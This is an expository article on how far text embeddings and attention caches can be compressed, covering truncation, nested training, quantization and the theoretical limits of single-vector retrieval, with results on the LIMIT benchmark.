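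Text embeddings can remain useful when only their first coordinates are kept. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two large models classified texts almost as well with 8 coordinates, 0.2% of the total, as with all of them. Search needed more coordinates, and scores still fell by about 1.5 points at 512. The smaller E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to 128 of its 1,024 coordinates.

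Accuracy can also drop abruptly. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C". It proves that, for some sets of comparisons, accuracy collapses once the space has too few dimensions by a constant factor. It links this result to the sharp drops seen when about 90% of coordinates are removed.

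Nested embeddings, also called Matryoshka embeddings, are trained to be truncated. The training loss covers several shortened versions of each vector as well as the full one, so the first coordinates have to be useful alone. But nested training doesn't guarantee robustness to compression. When Kisako and colleagues cut and rounded embeddings to 1% of their size, one nested model kept 95.1% of its search score and another kept only 66.0%, while a model without nested training kept 96.0%.

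DeepSeek's models shrink the KV cache in a similar way. For each token, every layer stores one short vector, called a latent, and computes the keys and values from it. In *DeepSeek-V2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the latent has 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, while ordinary attention with the same heads would store 32,768. DeepSeek compared two models of about 250 billion weights each. The one with latents used 4% as much cache and scored 59.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.5% for the one with ordinary attention. It had no lost accuracy to recover because it was trained with latents from the start.

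SliceGPT removes coordinates from the hidden states of a trained model (Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues, 2024). It first rotates the hidden state, as QuaRot does, but chooses the rotation so that some coordinates vary a lot and others hardly at all. It then deletes the coordinates that hardly vary, along with the rows and columns of the weight matrices that use them. Removing 25% of the weights this way left LLaMA-2 70B and OPT 66B with 99% of their accuracy, but the much smaller Phi-2 with 90%.

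### The limit on combinations

An embedding-based search engine turns the query and the documents into vectors, then returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a fixed number of dimensions, such a system can't return every possible combination of documents.

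Their argument is about room. Suppose every set of k documents is the right answer to some query, and each right document must outscore each wrong one by at least 2γ. Queries with different answers then need vectors at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of vectors of length 1 can be that far apart, which gives

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^dimensions

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, a representation needs at least 12 dimensions to return every pair of documents and at least 425 to return every set of 100.

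The second figure is less meaningful than it looks, because no number of dimensions would allow a gap of 0.2 for sets of 100. In the later version of *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues show that the largest possible gap for sets of k in a large collection is about 1/√k, however many dimensions there are. For sets of 100, that is 0.1.

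Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Every query has two right answers, always from the same group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair in that group. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

| System | Coordinates | Right profiles in top 100 of 50,000 | Right profiles in top 2 of 46 |
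|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | Matches words | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Random guessing would put 4.3% of the right profiles in the top 2 of 46. Word matching does well because the queries repeat the profiles' wording. Its score on the small version fell by 89% when synonyms replaced the listed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 profiles and the queries together.

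Scores rose with the number of coordinates. In the small version, Promptriever found 6.1% of the right profiles with 32 coordinates and 54.3% with 4,096. Qwen3 Embedding also has 4,096 coordinates but did far worse, so something else must matter too.

### Is dimension to blame?

In principle, five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each query a polynomial that is positive at its right documents and negative at all the others. With two right documents, the polynomial has to change sign at most four times, so it needs at most five coefficients. The query's vector consists of these coefficients, and each document's vector consists of powers of its number. With k right documents per query, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however large the collection. Wang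 and colleagues reach nearly the same result by another method and conclude that, since the space has room for good vectors, the difficulty is in learning them.

This construction needs absurd precision, because the fourth power of 50,000 is about 6 × 10¹⁸. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculate the margin it guarantees between right and wrong scores. For LIMIT it comes to less than 10⁻²⁰, which wouldn't survive rounding the coordinates to 32 bits. Okajima and Yoshida (2026), in *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?*, prove that returning every set of k out of N documents requires

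bits per coordinate × dimensions ≥ constant × k × ln(N)

At any fixed precision, the number of dimensions must therefore grow with the logarithm of the collection's size. Bangachev and colleagues find the same slow growth for the widest possible margin, which requires a number of dimensions proportional to k × ln(n/k). This helps explain how a system can search billions of documents using vectors with about 1,000 coordinates.

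Real embeddings have more than enough dimensions for LIMIT, even without extreme precision. Suppose each item a person can like gets a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, and a profile's vector is the sum of its 48 items. When we search for an item, profiles that include it score about 1 and the others score about 0, each give or take 0.11. The highest of 50,000 wrong scores would be around 0.45, so even this crude embedding would find nearly every right profile.

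Trained models don't find such a solution easily. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples with different items, and it put only 2.8% of the right profiles in its top 10. S and colleagues raised the share from about 1% to 40% by training on some of LIMIT's own queries and testing on the rest. But all the right profiles were then in the top 50, which suggests the model had mostly learned which 46 people are ever the answer. Picking 10 of those 46 at random would find 22% of the right profiles.

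*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming poor retrieval on too few dimensions. The researchers kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, even with only 768 coordinates, while query vectors from trained models rarely retrieved more than 50%. After training on LIMIT's queries, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered them perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right profiles for new queries.

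Even when a good vector exists for each query, there may be no simple rule for computing it from the query's words, so better training may not close the gap. Using several vectors per text seems more promising. A model with one vector per token found 99.8% of the right profiles for new LIMIT queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) also describes search tasks where single vectors must be exponentially large but sets of vectors can stay a manageable size.

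### Few precise coordinates or many coarse ones

An embedding's storage is its number of coordinates times the bits per coordinate, so 64 bits can hold two coordinates at 32-bit precision or the signs of 64 coordinates. Kisako and colleagues compared such choices for five embedding models. The table shows the best setting they found for gte-Qwen2, whose embeddings have 3,584 coordinates of 32 bits each. For these results, they first rotated the embeddings so that the coordinates they kept were the directions of greatest variation. Scores are relative to the uncompressed embedding.

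| Storage limit | Classification | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 coordinates × 4 bits: 99.5% | 8 × 1 bit: 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 × 8 bits: 100.0% | 64 × 1 bit: 52.1% |
| 1% | 64 × 16 bits: 100.0% | 512 × 2 bits: 95.3% |
| 10% | 256 × 16 bits: 100.0% | 2,048 × 4 bits: 98.9% |

The classification tasks were mostly simple, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, which a couple of directions can separate. Search has to distinguish a document from thousands of similar ones, which may differ in any of many directions. Deleting a coordinate loses the differences it recorded, while rounding it keeps them approximately. Rounding errors in different coordinates also partly cancel in the dot product. More coordinates were generally better than more bits for grouping similar texts and for rating the similarity of two sentences, too.

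Keeping more coordinates at lower precision helps only up to a point. At 0.01% of the original storage, all five models lost more than half their search score, however that storage was split between the number of coordinates and their precision. With milder compression, Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, found that 8-bit embeddings performed about as well as 32-bit ones on several of the task types they tested. Halving the number of coordinates made no significant difference, but quartering it did. Keeping an eighth of the coordinates at 8 bits each cut storage 32-fold and preserved 94.4% of performance across 38 tasks, with the largest losses again in search.
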